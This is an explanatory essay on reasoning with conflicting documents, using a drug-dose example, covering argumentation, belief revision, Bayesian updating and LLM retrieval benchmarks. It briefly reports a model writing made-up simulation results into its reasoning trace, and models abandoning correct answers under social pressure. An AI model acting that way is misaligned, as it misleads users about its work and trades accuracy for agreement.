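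Rescher also had a method for choosing among the subsets, which *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) restates. The reasoner sorts the premises into ranked categories, takes a maximal consistent subset of the top category, then adds as many premises from the next category as consistency allows, and so on. If the two official documents rank highest, the result is {b, d} and the dose is 20 mg. If only the register ranks highest and the other three are ranked equally, {a, d} and {b, d} both remain and the dose is undecided. The method can therefore decide the dose only when someone supplies a good enough ranking.

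### A system that asks a model to verify and to refute

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a version of Belnap's computer in which a language model is the source. For each simple claim, the system asks the model in separate prompts whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. The claim gets T if it is only verified, F if it is only refuted, B if it is both, and N if it is neither. Each of the two answers can also take a third value, for replies that don't fit the expected formats, but no reply in their question-answering experiment needed it. The system asks several times, takes the majority answer, and stores it so that the claim's value can't change during a proof.

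They first tested the paired questions without the logic. They made two collections of 400 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Each question had a proposed answer, and half of these answers were correct. Six models judged the answers, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. For comparison, the same models judged each answer with a single true-or-false question.

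The evaluation used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "true" and "false". Each F1 score combines precision (the share of claims given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of claims deserving a label that get it). The larger models' scores rose from 0.633 to 0.699 on GPQA and from 0.657 to 0.736 on SimpleQA, and the average gain across all models was about 6 points. But the score counts only the roughly 54% of claims that came out as T or F, whereas the single question produced a verdict every time. Asking twice also used roughly twice as much text.

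A gain of six points seems modest when the system abstains on nearly half the questions. A judge that skips hard cases should score better on the rest, and the comparison doesn't show whether a single-question judge would have gained as much by skipping the cases where its confidence was lowest. Allen and colleagues reply that models' confidence scores are unreliable, and that their method also shows why the system abstained. This explanation is useful, because a user can do more with the knowledge that a model's judgments conflict than with a low confidence score.

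A verdict of B may not always reflect a conflict in what the model knows. About 30% of all verdicts were B. In a breakdown of SimpleQA by topic, the GPT models gave B 59% of the time and almost never gave N, while the Claude models gave B about 20% of the time and N about 30%. The prompts used there may explain part of this. In the verifying prompt, the model's stated goal is not to find fault, while in the refuting prompt it is to build a case against the answer. A model that readily follows both instructions will produce many Bs regardless of what it knows.

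The second test ran the whole system on a medication database of 28 general rules and 200 facts, such as which class a drug belongs to. Some of the rules were deliberately wrong.

1. The program applied the rules to the facts until nothing new came out. This turned the 228 asserted statements into 940, of which 712 were inferred.
2. GPT-4o tried to verify each inferred statement three times and to refute it three times.
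3. Where GPT-4o refuted a statement, the program stored the denial next to it.
4. A checker tested whether the whole store was still satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of the logic's values fits everything in it.

The system found 92 contradictions and two gaps. One of the false rules classified all opioids as non-addictive, and GPT-4o refuted this for each of the 25 opioids in the database. It also rejected the claims that beta-blockers are safe in asthma and that Valium is not addictive. The store remained satisfiable, and the contradiction about whether Valium is addictive didn't affect the correct conclusion that it is a sedative.

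The figure of 92 is less impressive than it sounds, because a few false rules each produced many contradictions. Allen and colleagues call the example deliberately artificial, and any pharmacology textbook would correct the errors they describe. The test does show that the containment works in a running program. Applying the rules took six milliseconds, and the program spent nearly all of the 13 minutes waiting for the model.

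### What the soundness guarantee covers

The title's "sound and complete" refers to the proof procedure, which derives only what follows from the premises in the logic (soundness) and can derive everything that does (completeness). Co-author Thomas Ferguson had already proved both properties for the underlying logic, R. B. Angell's logic of analytic containment, under every possible assignment of values to simple claims. The model's stored verdicts are one such assignment, so the earlier result applies here too.

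The proof requires the verdicts to stay fixed but not to be correct, so it would still hold if the system chose each verdict by coin toss and stored the result. Allen and colleagues state clearly that the theorems cover how the reasoner treats the verdicts, not their quality. If GPT-4o had verified the claim that opioids are non-addictive, the system would have found no contradiction there and would have passed the error on to anything inferred from it, without violating the guarantee.

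The guarantee also doesn't cover the translation between formulas and words. A model can evaluate "Addictive(valium)" but not "Addictive(compound7)", and an obscure name can produce an N even when the model has information about the thing named.

The contradictions in the medication test were context–memory conflicts, between a supplied database and what GPT-4o had learned in training. Handling conflicts between documents would require including the documents in the two prompts. Allen and colleagues suggest doing this, with separate searches for evidence that verifies a claim and evidence that refutes it, but they leave it to future work.

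### A patient who needs a dose

A patient who asks for the daily limit and learns that the 20 mg claim is "both" still doesn't know how much to take. Defenders of paraconsistent logic can answer that a system has to notice a conflict before it can choose a side, and that it can use the four values to decide what to do next. It should compare the sources after a B and search for more after an N. Huq and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions when they label retrieved evidence as sufficient, conflicting or insufficient. Allen and colleagues compare their system's silence to a diagnostic program passing a hard case to a doctor, which is better than a confident wrong diagnosis.

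This is a good defence of the logic as a first stage, but it leaves the choice between conflicting claims to a second stage. Many conflicts have a right answer. When one of the pages is out of date, a system that stops at "both" fails to give an answer that it might have worked out from the publication dates. Belnap's values also don't record which source made each claim and when, which is the information the second stage needs most. A designer would have to keep the documents alongside the values.

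The objection does leave out the partial answers. The assistant can still use the maximal consistent subsets, or N4 with suitable rules, to work out that 20 mg a day is within the limit on either figure and that 60 mg exceeds both. A patient with a packet of 20 mg tablets could act on that tonight and ask a pharmacist about the conflicting figures in the morning.

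## Leaving the weighing to the trained model

Argumentation, belief revision and paraconsistent logic all need someone to turn the documents into sentences or arguments before reasoning starts. People who would rather leave the weighing to the trained model object that this step throws away much of the evidence. The newsletter in the drug-limit example might say that the regulator "may have withdrawn" the notice, while a more careful newsletter might give the date of the withdrawal and a reference number. Both become the same argument c, with the same attack on the notice. A model that reads the text also gets the hedge, the date and the web address, and it was trained on a vast number of rumours and official corrections.

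Shortening texts can even create conflicts. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets on the results page gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different parts of the company's history, such as its divisions and its first cars. A graph built from the snippets would contain attacks between dates that are all correct.

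A designer can add any such cue to a graph as a further argument or ranking, but has to think of it in advance. Gradual semantics allows for degrees of strength, but Freedman and colleagues get their base scores by prompting a language model. If the model already rates each argument's strength, it is fair to ask why a fixed formula should combine the ratings.

One possible reason to weigh sources with a formula instead of the trained model is that the formula does it better. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of picking the more credible source in 200 factual conflicts. GPT-4o-mini's own choice was right 78.3% of the time. A formula with fixed weights for qualities such as authority and recency was right 75.6% of the time, but one that gave more weight to the qualities on which the sources differed most reached 82.7%. Gaps this small on 200 cases could be partly luck.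 The best formula also still depended on a language model to read the cues and score each document.

### Probability as the standard

Without a standard, any answer a model gives would count as good weighing. Researchers most often propose probability as the standard. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) describes two parts of it. Under the probability norm, degrees of belief are probabilities that rise or fall with the evidence. Under the calibration norm, they also match how often claims turn out to be true, so about nine in ten of the claims a reasoner believes with 90% confidence are true.

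Bayes' theorem fixes the size of each change. Let W be "the regulator withdrew the notice" and e a piece of evidence:

P(W | e) / P(not W | e) = [P(e | W) / P(e | not W)] × [P(W) / P(not W)]

The left side is the odds of W after the evidence. The last factor is the odds before it, and the factor in between, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better W predicts the evidence than its negation does. With some invented figures, the newsletter and the register combine like this:

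1. Regulators withdraw one such notice in ten, so the odds of withdrawal start at 1 to 9.
2. The newsletter would report a withdrawal 60% of the time if there was one and 10% of the time if there wasn't. The ratio is 6, the odds become 6 to 9, and the probability of withdrawal is 40%.
3. The register would still list the notice as in force 5% of the time if the regulator had withdrawn it, and 95% of the time if not. The ratio is 1/19, the odds become 6 to 171, and the probability falls to about 3.4%.

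If a notice in force gives the right limit 95% of the time, even when an old leaflet contradicts it, there is about a 92% probability that the limit is 20 mg. The unranked attack graph gave no dose. The advice to the patient should also depend on how much harm each error would do. If an overdose does far more harm than an unnecessarily low dose, the assistant should recommend staying within 20 mg even when the two limits are equally likely.

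Because the ratios multiply, the order of the documents makes no difference, but repetition does if the reports are independent. If three more newsletters had each checked with the regulator, the odds would be 6⁴ to 171, and the withdrawal would be 88% likely despite the register. If all three had copied the first, the figure would stay at 3.4%. Dung's theory treats these two cases alike, but to tell them apart somebody still has to find out whether the newsletters checked for themselves.

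The usual argument for obeying these rules comes from betting. Suppose an assistant gives 20 mg a probability of 0.6 and 40 mg a probability of 0.5, and will pay those amounts for bets that each return 1 if they win. It pays 1.10 for the two bets and gets back at most 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

Bayes' theorem doesn't supply the 60% and the 10%. Someone who badly overrates newsletters can follow it perfectly and reach the wrong dose, just as ASPIC+ will apply a bad ranking. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses a small evaluator to convert retrieved passages into probabilistic evidence before the model writes its answer. The bolder claim is that a trained model has already learned reasonable probabilities, without anyone writing them down.

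### How close models come

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) tested GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Falcon and Qwen models. In one item, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The study measured the probability a model gave each name before and after the speaker said "I prefer reading social observers". It also measured the probability the model gave that remark for a Shakespeare fan and for an Austen fan. If the model follows Bayes' theorem, the log odds between the two authors should shift by the log of the remark's likelihood ratio.

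Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 for a Qwen model about a hundred times larger. Larger models did better in almost every case. However, the shifts were too small in every model, which a correlation can fail to show. Even the Qwen model's shifts were less than half the size its own likelihoods implied, which would reduce the register's factor of 19 to about 4. The models were raw text predictors with no training as assistants, and none was large, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

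A Bayesian who expects to become more confident should already be more confident. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites 2024 experiments in which models violated a version of this rule, called the martingale property, on simple synthetic data.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer models and let some of them reason before answering. In each test, the model plays Twenty Questions, asking yes-or-no questions about a hidden animal and updating the probability of each candidate after every reply. There are no standard figures for how likely a "yes" is for each animal, so they built the Bayesian reference from the model's own estimates for the individual replies. The test therefore measures whether the model's updates are consistent with those estimates, not whether the estimates are accurate.

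Without reasoning, all five models soon diverged from a Bayesian agent playing the same game, and they ended up giving the right animal a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than the agent did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten replies, and the gap narrowed for all three models that could reason. Reasoning brought the models close to the exact answer on a second task, in which they classified invented proteins from experiments whose error rates were in the prompt.

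The models were less consistent across conversations than within one. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related future events in separate chats, they could construct Dutch books in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. So an assistant that weighs four documents coherently for one patient may still give the next patient figures that are inconsistent with the first patient's.

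Neither task tests the hardest part of the drug-limit example. The protein task gives the unreliability of each experiment, while the patient's assistant has to judge how often trade newsletters are wrong. Kim and colleagues come closer with two older models. Passages citing a reputable source raised the models' stated confidence more than anonymous posts did, but didn't always raise their accuracy. When GPT-3.5 received a corrupted solution to a maths problem, its average confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o coped better with mixed evidence on science questions. Adding contradictory sentences to a correct passage lowered both its confidence and its accuracy by only one point, so staying confident was reasonable.

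Training can bring a model closer to the norm. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that recommends flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. The model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant 69% of the time after training on the flights users actually preferred, and 84% of the time after training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. Even a wrong recommendation from the Bayesian assistant shows which flight the evidence so far supported, information that the user's actual choice doesn't provide.

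### Prompts, training and debate

We can leave the weighing to the model and still improve the model. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, collected 1,814 real questions with about ten web paragraphs each, and found explicit contradictions in 57.2% of them. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since replaced by stronger models, fell well short when grouping the competing answers and explaining the reasons behind them.

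The simplest remedy is a better prompt. In the two-step method of Cattan and colleagues, the model reads definitions of their five categories, from "no conflict" to "misinformation", and picks the one that fits the documents, then writes an answer with that label in the prompt. On their 458 questions, this raised the share of responses that handled the conflict appropriately by 9 points on average. They report a gain of 5.5 points from doing both steps in one pass, though their scores for individual models give an average gain of nearly 7. Most of the improvement came on contested questions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose from 36% to 73%.

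The main weakness is labeling accuracy. The best model chose the right category only 65.3% of the time, and supplying the correct category would have gained 24 points. The prompts also hardly changed how often the response contained the correct answer, which was already around 90%. Prompts can make more difference on harder material. In the *ConflictRAG* experiments, a single prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to find and classify conflicts before answering raised accuracy from 49.2% to 63.1% on questions where the documents contradicted the model's memory.

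Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained the procedure into the model instead. They fine-tuned four open models to write a trace with fixed stages:

1. Judge whether each document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant, and note its key fact and the quality of its source.
2. Assign the whole set to one of Cattan and colleagues' five categories.
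3. Write an answer with citations, or refuse because the evidence is insufficient.

The training and validation set had 943 examples, and the test set had 736 others. The clearest gain was in refusing when appropriate, where the F1 score was at most 0.429 before training and at least 0.826 after it, even with a forty-word prompt. With that short prompt, training on the answers alone did worse on every measure. Both sets include refusal examples from the same published collection, which may inflate the result.

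But the trained models were not consistently better at finding the true answer when there was one. They improved in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. For the patient, this means an assistant that is better at detecting when the documents can't support a dose, but not necessarily better at picking the right one. The traces also made the output about ten times longer.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents MADAM-RAG, a system in which copies of a model debate the answer to a question. Each copy answers from a single document. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a joint one with an explanation. The first copies then receive the joint answer and keep or revise their own. This repeats until no answer changes, for at most three rounds. Because each copy sees only one document, a claim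 found in a single source is less likely to be lost when other documents repeat a conflicting one.

They tested it on questions with planted misinformation (FaithEval), questions about people or things that share a name (AmbigDocs), and their own set of 500 questions that mixes both problems with irrelevant pages (RAMDocs). A response counted as correct only if it gave every correct answer and no false ones.

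| Score with all documents in one prompt → with debate | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

Debate helped every time, but the best RAMDocs score was only 34.4, and scores fell as the amount of misinformation grew. The test may be somewhat unfair to methods that rely on credibility cues, because its false documents are real passages with one name swapped for another, and their wording contains few signs that they are false.

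Separate readers have a more basic problem when documents matter only in combination. The newsletter and the register contain no dose, so if a patient asked for one, their readers would have nothing to report. The aggregator would have to work out that both documents are relevant to the notice.

Reading documents one by one can also fail. In *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026), a small model extracted an answer from each Chinese or English document, and fixed rules then grouped the answers. This system scored 97% when the documents used stock phrases such as "the answer is". On 100 questions without those phrases it scored 30%, while the same model reading everything in one prompt scored 65% to 68%. The fixed rules scored 100% when given the correct extractions, so the system failed at extracting answers from ordinary prose. The result favours leaving the text whole, though the paper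 tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

Picking a winner too early also hurts performance. Khan, Khalid and colleagues studied the memory that debating models share in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026). When the memory passed on the ranked set of conflicting claims instead of only the top one, the F1 score rose by 0.34, and successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 of 122 poisoned items.

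### Can anyone check the weighing?

A patient who doubts an argumentation system's answer can look up the attack responsible and dispute it. A trained model spreads its weighing over billions of parameters, none of which is labelled as the newsletter's credibility, so the patient has no specific step to dispute. This seems the most serious objection to leaving the weighing to the model, especially in medicine.

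The usual reply is that the model can write down its reasons. A program can check traces like those of Mishra and colleagues stage by stage, because each stage has a fixed set of labels. The stages also seem to affect the answer. Supplying correct judgements of the documents improved the citations, and supplying the correct type of conflict slightly improved how the models handled the conflict.

But written reasons can be false. On a harder version of the protein task, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but had no means of running one, so it reported made-up results. A reader of the trace would have seen a sound method and no sign that the numbers were invented. Filbry and colleagues fixed this by giving the model a Python environment, where it ran a real simulation and came close to the reference. Stated probabilities need a similar check. *When Agents Say One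 Thing and Do Another* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's stated beliefs obey the probability axioms from whether they match its actions, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute three scores that anyone can read: how well a document matches the question in meaning, how well it agrees on the facts, and how likely the model is to be able to answer without the document. But the generator receives these scores as learned vectors, so a user can't see how much each one affected the answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues could decode the flight model's estimate of a user's tastes from its middle layers. Changing that estimate partly changed the model's recommendations, though no single layer accounted for the whole effect.

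A model's weighing is harder to contest than to read. A user can always argue with a model, but a model may yield to an argument with very little content, as some did when they gave up the correct capital of Spain for the sake of friendship. The user needs a change to one judgement to change the answer by the right amount. A written-out Bayesian calculation does this. Filbry and colleagues therefore recommend letting models do the updating but keeping an explicit record of their beliefs that people can inspect. This gives up part of the original position, because some of the weighing now happens outside the model. But it would let a pharmacist who trusts the newsletter see that its report would have to be 171 times likelier with a withdrawal than without one, instead of 6 times, for the withdrawal to be as likely as not.

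## Where the theories give different answers

When the assistant reads the four documents in their original order, grounded semantics accepts that the notice is in force but gives no dose, Dalal's revision operator gives 40 mg, lexicographic revision gives 20 mg, and summed merging ends in a tie.

| Method | Newsletter read last | Second copy of the leaflet | Register ranked above newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
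| Grounded extension | in force, no dose | in force, no dose | in force, no dose |
| Preferred extensions | in force, 40 or 20 mg | in force, 40 or 20 mg | in force, 40 or 20 mg |
| Dalal's operator | withdrawn, 40 mg | in force, 40 mg | in force, dose depends on order |
| Lexicographic revision | withdrawn, 40 mg | in force, 20 mg | in force, dose depends on order |
| Summed merging | tie | 40 mg, notice undecided | in force, no dose |
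| Maximal consistent subsets | {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} | {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} | {a, d}, {b, d} |
| Belnap's values | both claims "both" | both claims "both" | both claims "both" |

In the middle column, the assistant reads the copy right after the original. In the last column, the revision operators apply the ranking by processing the newsletter before the register, and merging applies it by counting the register twice. The one-way attack in Dung's graph already represents this ranking.

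### The order of reading

Suppose the assistant reads the leaflet, the notice, the register and finally the newsletter. Before it reads the newsletter, it believes under either revision operator that the limit is 20 mg and the notice is in force. Only one of the three possible worlds contains a withdrawal, and in that world the limit is 40 mg. The success postulate requires the assistant to believe the newsletter, so it concludes that the limit is 40 mg. An assistant that stores only the sentences it has accepted directly reaches the same conclusion. The three methods gave different answers when the register came last, but they agree here because the assistant read the least reliable document last.

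Dalal's operator ends in each of the three worlds for eight of the 24 possible reading orders, so each world is equally likely when the documents are shuffled at random. Lexicographic revision gives 20 mg in nine orders, 40 mg with the notice withdrawn in nine, and 40 mg with the notice in force in six.

The grounded extension is {d} in all 24. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2014) classifies the effects that a new argument can have on the extensions. Adding the newsletter last is a "conservative" change, which leaves the extensions the same, because the register already defeats the newsletter. Adding the register last is a "questioning" change under preferred semantics, because the number of extensions rises from one, {a, c}, to two. The paper also defines a counterpart of the success postulate, called Priority to Recency, which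 requires the new argument to be accepted. Dung's semantics don't guarantee this, which is an advantage when the new argument comes from a trade newsletter.

Ignoring order is a mistake when the order is evidence. If a patient writes "I take 20 mg a day" and then "sorry, 40 mg", belief revision correctly accepts 40 mg. In Dung's theory, the two messages attack each other and both stay undecided unless someone adds a preference for corrections.

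### Repetition

A second copy of the leaflet breaks the tie in summed merging. It adds 1 to the total distance of the 20 mg world and nothing to either 40 mg world, so the totals become 3, 2 and 2. The assistant now answers 40 mg, but the merged result still doesn't determine whether the notice is in force.

Dung's verdicts stay the same because the copy only duplicates attacks that the graph already contains. More generally, Leila Amgoud said in a talk included in *Arg-LPNMR 2016 Proceedings* (Gaggl, Nieves and Strass, 2016) that the number of attackers an argument has matters in semantics that score arguments but not in those based on extensions. In the earlier example with one supporter and one attacker, a second supporter at 0.8 raises the claim's score from 0.60 to 0.68 under DF-QuAD and from 0.52 to 0.75 under quadratic energy.

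In revision, a copy of a document affects the answer only through its position in the reading order. A copy read straight after the original has no effect. If the assistant reads the copy after the other documents, the answer under lexicographic revision changes from 20 mg to 40 mg, because the old leaflet now counts as the newest information.

Maximal consistent subsets don't change either, because a set contains each sentence only once. In *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation*, Vesic (2014) notes that other approaches keep the duplicates, for example when several voters state the same opinion and their number matters. He also mentions a rule that selects the consistent subsets with the most members. If we keep both copies of the leaflet, that rule drops {b, d} and gives 40 mg.

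Counting reports is right only when they are independent rather than copied, and whether they are independent depends on the question. Suppose twenty publishers each checked the limit with the regulator in 2019, without copying one another, and printed 40 mg. Their leaflets are strong evidence of the 2019 limit, but they are no evidence about whether the regulator lowered it in 2024, because they would give the same figure either way. A report should add weight only if it could have come out differently, independently of the others, had the claim been false.

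None of the formulas tests whether one claim repeats another. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents a debate system that combines several of the theories: its types of attack come from ASPIC+, its rule of minimal change from AGM, and its strengths from Bayesian probability. The system scores a thesis by multiplying the average strength of its n claims by n/(n + 1). A thesis with one claim at 0.8 scores 0.40, and a thesis with two such claims scores 0.53. The score rises even if the second claim restates the first, so the debating models have to detect the repetition themselves.

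### Ranking the sources

Without a ranking, {a, c} is a maximal consistent subset of the four documents but not a preferred extension of Dung's graph. The difference comes entirely from the one-way attack. If the newsletter can attack the register back, {a, c} becomes a preferred extension too. If we rank the register above the newsletter when choosing subsets, {a, c} is no longer selected and the two methods agree again.

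Cayrol (1995), in *On the Relation Between Argumentation and Non-Monotonic Coherence-Based Entailment*, proved a general result of this kind for a finite set of sentences in classical logic. An argument consists of a conclusion and a minimal consistent group of sentences that implies it. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the negation of a sentence the other relies on. If the graph contains every argument that can be built from the set, its stable extensions correspond one-to-one to the set's maximal consistent subsets. Vesic extended the result to preferred extensions.

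Half of the proof is short. Let S be a maximal consistent subset, and take all the arguments built from S.

1. None of them attacks another. An attack would require S to imply the negation of one of its own members, but S is consistent.
2. Any other argument relies on some sentence outside S. Adding that sentence to S would create a contradiction, since S is maximal, so S implies its negation. An argument built from S therefore attacks the outside argument.

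So these arguments form a stable extension. The other half, that every extension comes from a consistent set of sentences, takes more work.

The result holds only under strict conditions, and never for the grounded extension, because there is only one grounded extension and there may be many maximal consistent subsets. In a related setting, *Relevance in Structured Argumentation* (2018) shows that the grounded extension consists of the arguments built from sentences that all the maximal consistent subsets share. Grounded semantics then matches the most cautious policy for consistent subsets, which uses only premises that aren't part of any conflict.

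Vesic also shows that the attack relation can't be symmetric. For example, the three dosing pages from earlier conflict only when all three are combined, so any two together give an argument against the third. If every attack also ran in reverse, each page would attack the argument against it, and the system could accept all three. Symmetric attacks are harmless among the four drug documents only because each conflict is between two documents.

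The graph must also be complete. Suppose one person argues that the regulator withdrew the notice and the limit is therefore 40 mg, and another replies that the regulator did not withdraw it. If the graph contains only these two arguments, the reply is accepted, because it denies a premise of the first argument and nothing attacks it. But the sentences behind the two arguments have two maximal consistent subsets, one with the withdrawal and one without. The missing argument is the bare claim that the regulator withdrew the notice, which would attack the reply. Vesic gives an example with this structure and leaves open whether to add the missing arguments or judge the debate as people conducted it. Either choice is defensible, but omitting an argument can have the same effect as ranking the sources.

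In 2010, Amgoud and Vesic proved that when a system compares arguments from ranked information by their weakest link, its stable extensions match what Gerhard Brewka called preferred subtheories. These subtheories come from the same level-by-level procedure as Rescher's ranked subsets. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) studies similar correspondences for databases.

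Some researchers take these theorems as an objection to argumentation, since a program could find the consistent subsets directly and skip the graph. Vesic replies that a user may want to know why the system accepted a conclusion, and the system can explain this by showing the argument and its counterarguments. He adds that he and Leendert van der Torre found argumentation systems that give consistent results other than the maximal consistent subsets. The objection still seems right for a system that only has to output a dose.

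### Revising the argumentation system

Revision theorists have also applied their methods to argumentation. Moguillansky, Rotstein and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamics of Knowledge in Delp through Argument Theory Change*, add an argument to a set of rules and then remove only as much as they must so that nothing defeats it. They leave other contradictions in place. They give the example of a parliament that passes a new law, repeals the minor statutes that conflict with it, keeps the constitution, and doesn't try to make the whole legal system consistent.

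Revising by the newsletter's argument in this way would remove all or part of the register's argument. The success postulate would therefore bring back the problem with unreliable documents that arrive last. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) instead applies the AGM postulates to changes in the preferences between rules. If a pharmacist vouches for the notice, the assistant could rank the notice above the leaflet and keep all the documents and rules. This suits retrieved text better, since the assistant can change how it ranks a source but not what the source published.

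Mailly gives an example in which such opinions decide whether a report is accepted. WikiLeaks reports a secret plan for the US army to leave Afghanistan, the *New York Times* replies that the documents are fake, and Noam Chomsky says the media can't be trusted on military matters. Three people consider these arguments. The first trusts Chomsky most and doesn't count WikiLeaks as media, so Chomsky's argument defeats the newspaper's and the first person accepts the report. The second rejects the report because they count WikiLeaks as media too, and the third rejects it because they consider the newspaper the most credible source. If the first person's judgement is authoritative, the other two should revise their graphs to accept the report, but a majority vote would reject it.

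The AGM postulates don't always fit argumentation. James Delgrande considers the third and fourth, inclusion and vacuity, inappropriate for reasoning with exceptions, although *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* argues that they can work when the reasoner revises preferences. Suppose, for example, that the assistant has accepted the withdrawal because the newsletter reported it, and then learns that the newsletter prints unchecked rumours. An unchecked rumour can be true, so the new information is consistent with the withdrawal, and vacuity requires the assistant to keep believing in it. In an argumentation system, the new information undercuts the only argument for the withdrawal, so the assistant stops accepting it. In the *Arg-LPNMR* volume, Thomas Linsbichler and Stefan Woltran characterise AGM-style revision for a generalisation of Dung's frameworks and identify cases where no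 suitable operator exists.

### Are the theories rivals?

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from missing information about how the documents rank. If the register ranks above the newsletter, every method that can use the ranking gives the result that the notice is in force. If the notice also ranks above the leaflet, grounded semantics, weighted merging and the ranked subsets all give 20 mg. Lexicographic revision also gives 20 mg, provided the lower-ranked document of each pair comes first. Dalal's operator gives 20 mg in five of the six orders that meet this condition and 40 mg in the sixth (leaflet, notice, newsletter, register).

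When the ranking is incomplete, revision uses the order of arrival, merging uses the number of sources, and grounded semantics gives no answer. For retrieved documents, giving no answer is usually the better default, because their order may be arbitrary and documents that agree may not be independent.

The unchecked rumours show a deeper disagreement that a better ranking wouldn't remove. In AGM, a belief can remain after the reason for it is gone, until something contradicts it, whereas in argumentation a belief needs an argument that is still accepted. Argumentation seems right for a claim whose only support is a document in the prompt. Revision is more plausible for a fact a model learned from thousands of texts it can't identify, because requiring the original argument would rule out almost all of the model's beliefs.

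Otherwise, the theories can often work together. A system could store conflicting claims with Belnap's truth values, use argumentation to decide which claims it can defend, and revise its settled beliefs only when new information comes from a trusted source.

### How people judge defended arguments

All of Dung's standard semantics reinstate an argument once something defeats its attacker. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people reason this way. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. In one of six examples, the first argument is that Alex's car will stop because its battery isn't working. The attacking argument is that the battery works because it was changed today, and the defending argument is that the garage was closed.

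Participants rated the first conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the defence, so the defence restored only part of the lost confidence. In a separate check with 18 people, the defence lowered confidence in the attacker only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. If people still half believed the attacker, an incomplete recovery is reasonable. Gradual semantics also produces incomplete recovery, as it did for the notice in the earlier DF-QuAD chain.

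A second study, with 47 people, compared one defender with two that contradicted each other. For example, "Cody is a rabbit" and "Cody is a cat" both defeat the attacking claim that Cody is a bird. When the defenders contradict each other, preferred semantics accepts the defended argument and grounded semantics doesn't. Confidence in the defended argument recovered about equally in both groups, which favours preferred semantics, though a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

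*New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* (Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen) repeated the first study online. Among the 103 people who finished, confidence in the argument was 5.61 when it stood alone and 5.21 after it had been attacked and defended. Confidence was 5.12 in a different group that saw all three arguments at once, so the drop doesn't seem to come from the surprise of a late objection. But "the battery is working" and "the battery is not working" contradict each other, so participants may reasonably have read the attack between them as mutual. If the defender and attacker attack each other, the first argument belongs to only some of the preferred extensions, and a lower rating would agree with Dung's theory.

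Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, addressed this problem by asking 130 students in Luxembourg to draw the attacks within sets of three to five arguments. The students also marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. They did each task alone, then discussed it in a small group, then answered alone again. Discussion raised the share of expected attacks that students drew from 64% to 80%.

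| Semantics | Final judgements it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Grounded | 49.2% |
| Preferred | 68.0% |
| CF2 | 72.4% |

Guessing among the three answers would be right about a third of the time. CF2's lead over preferred semantics depends on one set of arguments, which contained a ring of three. On the two arguments where the predictions differed, 28 of the 50 final judgements agreed with CF2, 6 with preferred semantics and 16 with neither. Some of the agreement may also reflect conformity within the groups. The graphs the researchers intended predicted the students' judgements better than the graphs the students drew did, so the students may not have been reasoning from them.

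The researchers had intended one attack to be one-way because the attacking argument cited a newer publication, but students tended to draw it as mutual. These students didn't treat a later date as decisive on its own, though most readers may think the 2024 notice obviously overrides the 2019 leaflet.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues doubt that agreement with human judgement supports a semantics as a norm, since people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and few researchers conclude that probability theory is wrong. They do think that a normative theory should use concepts people find natural, so that people can follow it. Similarly, an assistant's explanation is more useful if a patient can see why the register defeats the newsletter.

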